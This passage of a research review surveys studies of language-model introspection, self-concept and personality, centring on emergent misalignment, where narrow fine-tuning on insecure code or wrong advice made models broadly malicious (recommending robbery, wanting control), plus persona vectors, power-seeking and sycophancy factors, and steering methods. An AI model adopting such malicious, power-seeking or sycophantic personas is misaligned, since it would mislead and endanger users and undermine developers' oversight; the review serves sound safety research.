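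Post-training can make a much bigger difference. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found that the base version of Gemma 3 27B claimed to notice an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. The post-trained version made no false claims but detected only 10.8% of injections at the strength tested. Removing the internal pattern that makes the model refuse requests raised detection to 63.8% and false claims to 7.3%. The model had apparently learned to deny having thoughts, which hid most of its ability to notice injections.

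The same study traced the ability to a particular stage of training in another open model, OLMo 3.1 32B. Training the model to imitate good replies did not teach it to distinguish injections from ordinary trials, but training it on pairs of better and worse replies did. Pairs on any topic worked to some extent, so the model didn't need examples about introspection. This suggests that two models could reason equally well but differ greatly in how well they detect their own states.

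How well a model appears to introspect also depends on the prompt. *Latent Introspection* (2026) tested whether open models detected injected concepts by examining the probabilities they assigned to possible answers. When the researchers added a document explaining how a model might introspect, the accuracy of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model fell from 75.2% to 37.9%, while Qwen-32B's accuracy rose. Comparing models with a single prompt could therefore rank them misleadingly. It is also hard to know how the newest commercial models would do, because outside researchers can't inject concepts into them.

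### Does GPT-4o have a self-concept?

People also use a sense of self without trying to describe it. If someone agrees to write an essay in favour of a policy they oppose, they often come to like the policy more. The effect is much weaker, or disappears, if somebody orders them to write it. One theory is that people feel uncomfortable when they freely do something that conflicts with their view of themselves, and they change their attitude to remove the conflict. Another is that they infer their attitudes from what they have chosen to do. In both theories, it matters that the person sees writing the essay as their own choice.

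Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) tried this with GPT-4o in *Kernels of Selfhood*. GPT-4o wrote an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, or about an unrelated topic in statistics, and then answered four questions about Putin. The researchers told it to ignore the essay and give its true perceptions. In the larger of two studies, with 900 conversations, they used half the prompts to order GPT-4o to write a particular essay. In the other half, they told it that it could choose freely, but that one kind would be more useful. The table gives the difference between its opinion of Putin after writing about him and its opinion after the unrelated essay, in standard deviations.

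| Essay | Ordered to write it | Told it could choose |
|---|---|---|
| For Putin | +0.95 | +1.24 |
| Against Putin | -0.81 | -1.09 |

The shift was about a third larger in both directions when GPT-4o appeared to have a choice. Lehr and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o has something that functions like a human sense of self, but they stress that this doesn't imply consciousness and is probably a form of mimicry.

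They also consider other explanations, the most obvious being that a language model tends to continue in the tone of the text before it, so a favourable essay leads to favourable ratings. People given no choice usually change little, so this tendency probably explains why GPT-4o's ratings shifted so much when it had no choice. It doesn't explain why choice made the shifts larger. GPT-4o might also have written more persuasive essays when it could choose, but controlling for Claude 3.5's ratings of the essays hardly changed the result.

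It is harder to rule out that GPT-4o was trying to please the researchers, although they told it to give its true perceptions to prevent this. The two sets of prompts differed in more than whether they offered a choice, because one was a polite request with a reason and the other was an order. GPT-4o may have learned to respond differently to requests and orders, or learned from human writing that people stand by what they choose to say.

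Even if the effect of choice is real, it is not evidence of introspection. GPT-4o's essay and the offer of a choice were both in the conversation, so another model could read them and infer the same attitude. If GPT-4o inferred its own attitude this way, that would fit the theory that people learn their attitudes from their own behaviour, and it would mean that a model can act as if it had a self-concept without any special access to its internal states.

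### Which parts go together?

The kinds of self-knowledge that a model can learn from text about AI seem to improve together. More capable models are better at identifying their family and predicting what assistants typically do. But there is little evidence that the kinds requiring access to a particular model's own workings form a single ability. When Binder and colleagues tested models trained to predict their own behaviour on the Situational Awareness Dataset, the models improved on a task much like those they had practised, but not consistently on the others. Models' performance also varied from task to task in *Me, Myself, and π*, and Bozoukov and colleagues found that models represent their awareness of different trained habits separately.

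Lindsey found that Claude Opus 4.1 did best on two introspection tasks when a concept was injected at the same layer, but a third task depended on an earlier layer. The model was best at noticing an injected concept when the injection was about two-thirds of the way through its layers. That layer was also best when the model had to name an injected concept while copying out a sentence correctly. In the third task, Lindsey put an unexpected word such as "bread" into the model's reply and asked whether it had meant to say it. The model usually said it was an accident, but it was more likely to call the word intentional if he had injected the matching concept earlier in the conversation. This effect was strongest when he injected the concept just past the middle layer, and it was absent at the layer that was best for the other two tasks.

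Even noticing an injected concept and naming it are partly separate abilities. When Lederman and Mahowald had a model say the injected word before they asked their question, it became much better at naming the concept but only slightly better at noticing the injection. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* likewise traced the two abilities to largely different parts of the model.

Some of these splits have human parallels. Kent Cochrane could describe his own character accurately without remembering any events from his life, and psychologists have long known that people invent explanations for their own behaviour. Lederman and Mahowald compare the models' guesses of "apple" to this habit, since people may also notice a real change in their own minds and then give the wrong account of it.

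## When training changes one trait, which others change with it?

Correlations across models can't show whether one trait produces another, a shared cause produces both, or developers happened to train for both. Changing one trait and measuring the others can help separate these possibilities. It is the strongest test of a property cluster because it probes the mechanism that Boyd's theory requires, not just which traits are correlated.

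Training changes a model's weights in whatever way most easily makes certain answers more probable, so it adjusts traits only indirectly. If training one trait also changes others, something in the model may connect them. However, examples of one trait usually contain others. Cheerful replies may also be longer and more cautious than average, and a model could learn all three habits separately. Almost any further training can also disturb a model's behaviour. Researchers therefore need a control, a second copy of the model that they train in the same way on similar examples without the trait.

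### From insecure code to hostility

In the best-known experiment of this kind, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o in 2025 on about 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. Afterwards the model sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, a result they called emergent misalignment.

According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect did not appear when the training code was secure, or when it was insecure but the request presented it as educational. Since the educational code was also insecure, learning to write insecure code can't be what made the model hostile.

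The size of the effect depends on which questions are asked. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the usual figure of 20% misaligned answers comes from eight questions that Betley and colleagues picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. The rate was 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance.

Training on wrong answers in areas other than code can also make a model broadly misaligned. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained three copies of GPT-4o in each of eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance: one on correct answers, one on obviously wrong answers and one on subtly wrong answers. All the copies trained on wrong answers became broadly misaligned, and none of those trained on correct answers did. For example, a copy trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a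 bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI also produced the effect with reinforcement learning. They rewarded a reasoning model, o3-mini, for wrong answers without showing it any examples to imitate. The reward is just a number, so the model can't have copied its malice from the wording of training examples.

The change was also easy to reverse, and the traits again changed together. The researchers took a GPT-4o that had learned to write insecure code and gave it 35 rounds of training, each on four good answers. Misaligned answers fell to 0.1% when the good answers were secure code, and to 0.5% when they were correct health advice, which had nothing to do with the original training.

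### Where the effect stays narrow

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the code experiment on GPT-4o and 12 openly available models. They had the models complete 240 unfinished sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". One model finished this with "end the friendship" after training on secure code, but described a confrontation with a gun after training on insecure code. They measured emergent misalignment as the difference between the two versions of each model, which excluded damage that any training on code would cause.

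GPT-4o again became misaligned. Of the 12 open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, the largest models from their families, became misaligned in both training runs. Three others did so in only one run. Across all 13 models, larger models tended to show a stronger effect (a correlation of 0.67), although GPT-4o's size is an outside estimate.

Which other traits change depends on the training data as well as the model. Schreiber and Goldstein cite work by James Chua and colleagues in which Qwen3-32B gave misaligned answers about 42% of the time after training on bad medical advice, but never after training on insecure code.

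The traits also develop at different points in training. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of models during training and found that, on average, the models had learned 93% of the skill of writing insecure code before they became detectably more hostile than their twins. A developer who stopped training at that point would have a model that writes insecure code but has little or no added hostility.

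However, the usual tests can miss an effect that is already present. Wang and colleagues found that an internal pattern associated with misalignment became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, although the model still gave no misaligned answers. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. The resulting models looked harmless on the standard questions, but their answers became misaligned when the system prompt was about coding. This effect was stronger in models that had seen more insecure code. The models had something like a bad character that appeared in coding contexts, which is broader than a technical habit but narrower than general hostility.

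Narrow training can also give models broader attitudes that aren't malicious. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) reports that models trained to take one narrow stance developed a broad ideology as a side effect.

### Finding a direction and pushing it

To explain why such traits change together, researchers look for directions in a network's activations, such as the concept vectors that Lindsey injected. They can measure how far the activations extend along a direction, or add a multiple of it to the activations and see how the model's behaviour changes.

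In 2025, Anthropic researchers found directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits, which they called persona vectors. To find one, they took the model's average activations while it showed a trait and subtracted the average while it didn't. Marks and colleagues report that this worked for evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up, and that adding a vector to the activations produced the corresponding behaviour. Activations also shifted along the same vectors when the model acquired a trait from a prompt, from examples or from training, which suggests that these different interventions partly use the same mechanisms.

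*The Assistant Axis* applied a similar method to whole characters. The researchers had three open models play 275 roles, from editor to ghost, and answer 240 questions in each. They averaged the activations for every role and computed:

Assistant Axis = average as the default Assistant − average over all the roles

This direction nearly matched the main dimension along which the roles differed. Consultants and reviewers were at one end, close to the Assistant, and ghosts, bards and hermits were at the other. When the researchers repeated the analysis with 240 traits, they again found one dominant dimension, with conscientious, methodical and calm at one end and flippant, mercurial and bitter at the other.

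Pushing a model along the axis changed many things at once. When told to be an economist, Qwen3 32B normally still said that Alibaba had developed it, but after a push away from the Assistant, it said it had been born in São Paulo. Harder pushes in that direction made some models write mystical prose. Pushing towards the Assistant made models much less likely to give harmful answers when told to play a villain.

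The researchers also gave two base models openings such as "I would describe myself as" and pushed them along the axis towards the Assistant. Both models' completions more often described someone friendly, kind or helpful. Gemma also produced fewer outgoing or anxious characters, while Llama produced fewer creative or curious ones. In people, these traits are only weakly related. The push seems to have selected a type of person, such as a therapist or consultant, along with the qualities writers usually give that type.

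Distance from the Assistant doesn't fully describe a character, though. Models playing an angel and a demon were about equally far from the Assistant, but those playing the demon gave more harmful answers.

### Selecting a character

Marks and colleagues propose that post-training selects and refines one of the many characters that a model learned to write in pre-training. In their persona selection model, every training example is evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is. One way to make this precise is Bayes' rule:

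new probability of a character ∝ old probability × chance that this character would give the answer

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The following invented numbers show the effect of a single example in which the Assistant hides a security flaw in its code.

| Character | Before | Chance of hiding a flaw | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent and honest | 90% | 0.1% | 6% |
| Careless | 9% | 10% | 60% |
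| Malicious | 1% | 50% | 34% |

The malicious character becomes 34 times as probable, so the model becomes more likely to express that character's opinions about humanity as well as write its code. If the user had asked for flawed code, all three characters would probably have supplied it, so the example would hardly change their probabilities. This explains why the educational version was harmless. It also explains inoculation prompting, in which developers keep the bad examples but add a request for the bad behaviour. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a case where this cut misaligned answers from about 20% to 3%, although targeted prompts could still bring the behaviour back. Marks and colleagues think it is somewhat too strong to say that training only updates the probabilities of characters.

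The best evidence for selection comes from Wang and colleagues. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into simpler features, to compare GPT-4o before and after training on bad advice. From 2.1 million features, they took the 1,000 whose activity had increased most, varied the strength of each one in the model, and kept the ten that best controlled misalignment. The most effective was normally active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding this "toxic persona" feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it made the misaligned copies behave better. Several of the other nine were associated with sarcasm.

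The ten features had different effects. The toxic persona feature made models recommend more illegal acts without making them less accurate, whereas a feature for satire made them less accurate. Copies also misbehaved differently depending on their training data. Those trained on insecure code more often expressed a wish for control, and those trained on bad advice more often gave users harmful advice. The traits that change together therefore belong to a family of related characters, each with its own set of faults.

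Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, suggest that harmful training also damages a model's ability to tell characters apart. They had four models answer a morality questionnaire ten times as each of 100 characters. GPT-4o chose the lowest or highest rating 19% of the time before training, 48% after training on secure code and 73% after training on insecure code. Its answers in each role also varied more between repeats. On the Big Five Inventory, extreme answers rose from 30% to 60% after training on insecure code but fell slightly after training on secure code.

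Costa and Vicente argue that choosing a villain would not by itself produce these results. When the original models played toxic characters, their ratings for care and fairness dropped, whereas most of the models trained on insecure code rated nearly everything highly. But a habit of choosing high ratings would produce the same pattern, so the questionnaire may have measured response bias instead of moral views. Much of the loss of repeatability also occurred after training on secure code (60%, compared with 75% after insecure code). The collapse may be real, and Costa and Vicente accept that the models could also be choosing a villain.

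### Twenty-four traits in three models

Emergent misalignment involves one kind of change, and researchers studied it because it was alarming. A fairer test would change many traits, good and bad, and measure all the others each time. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (Hunter, Terry and colleagues, 2026) did this with 24 traits, including narcissism, agreeableness, sycophancy, cooperation and claiming to be sentient.

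They used Qwen3.5-9B, its base model and the larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B, and strengthened one trait at a time in up to four ways:

- a system prompt that asked for the trait
- eight examples of it in the prompt
- training on 50 examples
- reinforcement learning, with an AI judge's score for the trait as the reward

The same judge, GPT-5.6-luna, then rated each altered model's answers on all 24 traits from 0 to 100, using at least 100 new questions per trait. The researchers had removed or rewritten questions whose answers also scored strongly on unintended traits. They excluded 24 of the 240 attempts to strengthen a trait because those attempts failed.

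Hunter and colleagues call a change in an untargeted trait spillover. Leaving out some details, the spillover from trait A to trait B is

(average score for B after strengthening A − average score for B before) / standard deviation of B's scores

The researchers first converted each score to a logit, log(q / (1 − q)), where q is essentially the score as a fraction of 100. This stretches the ends of the scale, so a rise from 90 to 93 counts about as much as one from 50 to 60. Other traits typically changed about a quarter as much as the targeted trait.

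To find out which traits changed together, they ran a factor analysis for each of the three models, with 73 to 89 altered versions of that model as the respondents. They used the 19 traits with the clearest counterparts in human psychology, and three factors emerged.

| Factor | Traits and average loadings |
|---|---|
| Grandiosity | Narcissism 0.86, claiming superintelligence 0.85, risk affinity 0.83, power-seeking 0.81, sycophancy 0.73, claiming sentience 0.54, acquiring resources 0.51 |
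| Warmth | Agreeableness 0.88, caring about the user 0.83, caring about animals 0.59, virtue ethics 0.50, neuroticism -0.43, spitefulness -0.44, punitiveness -0.68 |
| Principle | Honesty-humility 0.92, cooperation 0.78, rule-based ethics 0.75 |

Each factor's name is shorthand for the traits that load most strongly on it. Self-preservation and utilitarian ethics did not load strongly on any factor. Each factor was nearly the same in all three models, with congruence coefficients of at least 0.92, compared with 0.58 for the best 5% of random data.

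This agreement is impressive, but two of the three models are versions of the same Qwen model. Some of the respondents were also models that were only given a different prompt. When Hunter and colleagues looked only at models trained on examples to strengthen a trait, they found enough evidence for just one or two factors. The three factors therefore describe how traits change together across prompted and trained models combined.

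### Is this human personality?

The grandiosity factor resembles human narcissism. Hunter and colleagues cite correlations of about 0.3 to 0.4 between narcissism in people and both need for power and overrating one's own intelligence. A chatbot's claim to be superintelligent is a reasonable equivalent of the latter. Sycophancy fits less obviously with grandiosity, although manipulative people do use flattery. The warmth factor also resembles a pattern in people, since kind people tend to be less punitive.

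The factors can't confirm or refute the Big Five, however, because the 24 traits included only two of the five, agreeableness and neuroticism. With only one measure, neuroticism had little chance of forming its own factor.

The changes in individual traits resemble human patterns less than the factors do. In people, honesty-humility correlates at about -0.4 with narcissism. Training models on examples of honesty-humility lowered narcissism by 0.59 standard deviations, but training on narcissism left honesty-humility almost unchanged (-0.08). Narcissism training also did not increase spitefulness, though the two tend to go together in people. Training models to cooperate made them less agreeable (-0.52), more punitive (+0.62) and more willing to help with harmful requests (+0.84). Training them to sound certain lowered agreeableness by 2.2 standard deviations, one of the largest side effects,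 although we would expect almost no change based on human psychology.

The one-way effects are compatible with the persona selection model. Most professional basketball players are tall, but most tall people don't play basketball, so learning that a character plays professionally lets us infer more about its height than the reverse. A language model that infers one trait from another could show the same asymmetry. But if changing one trait affects another more than the reverse, the correlation between them will be a poor guide to what happens when a developer changes one of them.

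To test whether correlations between traits in people predict spillovers in models, Hunter and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 a summary of how the equivalent traits correlate in people and had it predict every spillover from training on examples. Its predictions correlated at 0.32 with the results, which is clearly better than chance, but Claude did about as well (around 0.35) when it had no particular theory to follow.

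A much simpler forecast did better than either. It assumed that a trait would change by the same amount whichever other trait the researchers targeted, and its predictions correlated at 0.58 with the results. Hunter and colleagues call this common movement drift. In Qwen3.5-9B, drift made the model care less about the user, claim sentience more often and refuse fewer harmful requests. These changes closely matched the differences between the finished assistant and its base model (a correlation of 0.88). So much of what looks like one trait affecting another may be further training partly undoing post-training. Those traits would still form a kind of bundle, because post-training had put them together and further training weakened them together.

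The best predictor of a model's spillover was the spillover in the other models trained on the same examples (0.71). The shared examples could explain this without any link between traits inside the models because, as Hunter and colleagues concede, no set of replies shows only one trait. The figure was still 0.63 with reinforcement learning, where each model learned from its own answers, so the examples are unlikely to be the whole explanation. However, all the models still had the same questions and judge.

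If traits correspond to directions, the activations should show the same structure as the behaviour. In an earlier version of the experiment, Hunter and colleagues measured how training on each of 24 traits shifted the activations of a smaller Qwen model. About half of each shift was common to all the traits. After they removed this shared part, traits that should have been opposites were no more opposed than random pairs. The behavioural grouping may therefore come from something more complicated than training moving the activations back or forth along a few directions.

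### One broad impression of badness

Nearly all these results depend on AI judges. When people form a good or bad overall impression of someone, it affects how they rate that person's particular traits, which psychologists call the halo effect. An AI judge that reads one menacing reply might likewise rate the model as narcissistic, spiteful and power-hungry, even if the reply shows only one of these traits. The ratings would then produce a factor that reflects the judge's bias rather than traits that occur together in the models.

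Comparing AI judges gives only limited protection against biased ratings. In Schreiber and Goldstein's study, two AI judges agreed moderately on 100 responses (rank correlation 0.60). In Hunter and colleagues' study, a second judge agreed closely with the first (0.92), but two language models may share a halo effect, and the researchers only spot-checked the ratings against human ones. Contreras found with 25 models that AI ratings can show a connection between self-description and behaviour that human ratings don't.

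The detailed results are better evidence against a large halo effect. A judge scoring from a general impression of badness should give a narcissistic model a lower score for honesty-humility and a higher score for spite, but both scores barely changed. The toxic persona feature likewise increased only some kinds of misbehaviour. A weaker halo effect could still inflate the correlations within the grandiosity factor. Wang and colleagues reduced the risk of a halo effect in their measure of emergent misalignment by counting only malicious, illegal or unethical answers and reading samples of them.

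### Does a new personality change reasoning?

In *BIG5-CHAT*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested whether giving a model a personality changes how well it reasons. They first trained small models on 846,304 Facebook posts by people whose Big Five scores were known, then used those models to write 100,000 short dialogues in which one speaker was high or low on a trait. They trained Llama 3 70B on the dialogues using two methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate that speaker, while direct preference optimisation trains it to prefer that speaker's reply to one from a speaker at the opposite end of the trait.

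The table gives average scores on tests of social, mathematical, commonsense and general reasoning, and of resistance to false beliefs. The model averaged 54.5 without personality training.

| Trait | Imitation: high | Imitation: low | Preference: high | Preference: low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 60.5 | 58.9 | 54.3 | 56.0 |
| Conscientiousness | 60.9 | 56.9 | 53.1 | 42.2 |
| Extraversion | 60.0 | 61.1 | 47.5 | 60.2 |
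| Agreeableness | 60.4 | 57.2 | 49.7 | 51.3 |
| Neuroticism | 58.7 | 61.2 | 36.9 | 57.5 |

Li and colleagues conclude that conscientious, agreeable, introverted and calm models reason better. They also conclude that this broadly matches findings in people, which is doubtful. In Stanek and Ones's data, people's cognitive ability is essentially unrelated to conscientiousness, agreeableness and extraversion. It is most clearly linked to openness, which made little difference to the models' reasoning. Only the neuroticism result is in the same direction as a human correlation, and that correlation is very weak.

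The training method also mattered more than most of the traits. Every model trained by imitation scored above the original, even the careless and disagreeable ones, mainly because they all did much better on commonsense questions. Agreeable models did better than disagreeable ones after imitation but slightly worse after preference training. The largest gap was between the neurotic and calm models, and it was widest in mathematics, where the neurotic model scored 22 and the calm one 62. A model trained to write like an anxious person may write about worrying instead of working through the problem, much as test anxiety lowers people's scores. If so, training would have changed its performance more than its ability.

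Newer tests mostly find smaller effects. *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities* (2026) gave personalities to Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. The effect on reasoning tests was largest at 7 billion and close to noise at 14 billion. The researchers suggest that larger models' reasoning depends less on the character they are playing, but one model family is weak evidence for a trend. *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026) pushed four models towards characters associated with good reasoning at different points in their answers. Three improved by about 1 to 4 percentage points on a hard test of knowledge and reasoning, while the fourth, Phi-4-reasoning, fell from 53% to 38.5%. The effect of personality on reasoning can therefore differ greatly between models.

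*The Geometry of Persona* (2025) reports that the directions for personality in a Qwen2.5 model are largely orthogonal (at right angles) to those for reasoning. This is limited evidence that the two are separate, because nearly all directions are close to right angles to each other in a space with so many dimensions. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.016, where 0 is a right angle and 1 means the same direction. Traits with orthogonal directions could also still affect each other in later layers.

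A more direct test is to hold a model's character steady and see whether its abilities suffer. *The Assistant Axis* did so with a method called activation capping:

h ← h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here h is the model's activations, v is the Assistant Axis with a length of 1, and h·v measures how far the activations extend towards the Assistant. If h·v is below a threshold τ, the formula raises it to τ. For example, if τ is 5 and h·v is 3, the formula adds 2v to the activations, but if h·v is 6, it changes nothing. Capping cut harmful answers to villain prompts by nearly 60%, without lowering scores on mathematics, knowledge, following instructions or emotional intelligence.

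However, the researchers had tried many settings and reported one that reduced harm while preserving ability. This is common practice. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025), for instance, uses two reasoning benchmarks to check that its changes to the Big Five have not gone too far. Choosing settings this way is sensible engineering, but it can make personality and reasoning look more separable than they are, because settings that damage both are less likely to be reported.

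This problem largely does not apply to the insecure-code models, since Costa and Vicente did not choose their training settings to protect test scores. All four of their models became clearly misaligned, but none lost a detectable amount of accuracy on 228 questions from MMLU. Two scored about 2.3 percentage points lower, which could be chance. MMLU tests knowledge more than long chains of reasoning, so a loss in multi-step reasoning could have gone unnoticed.
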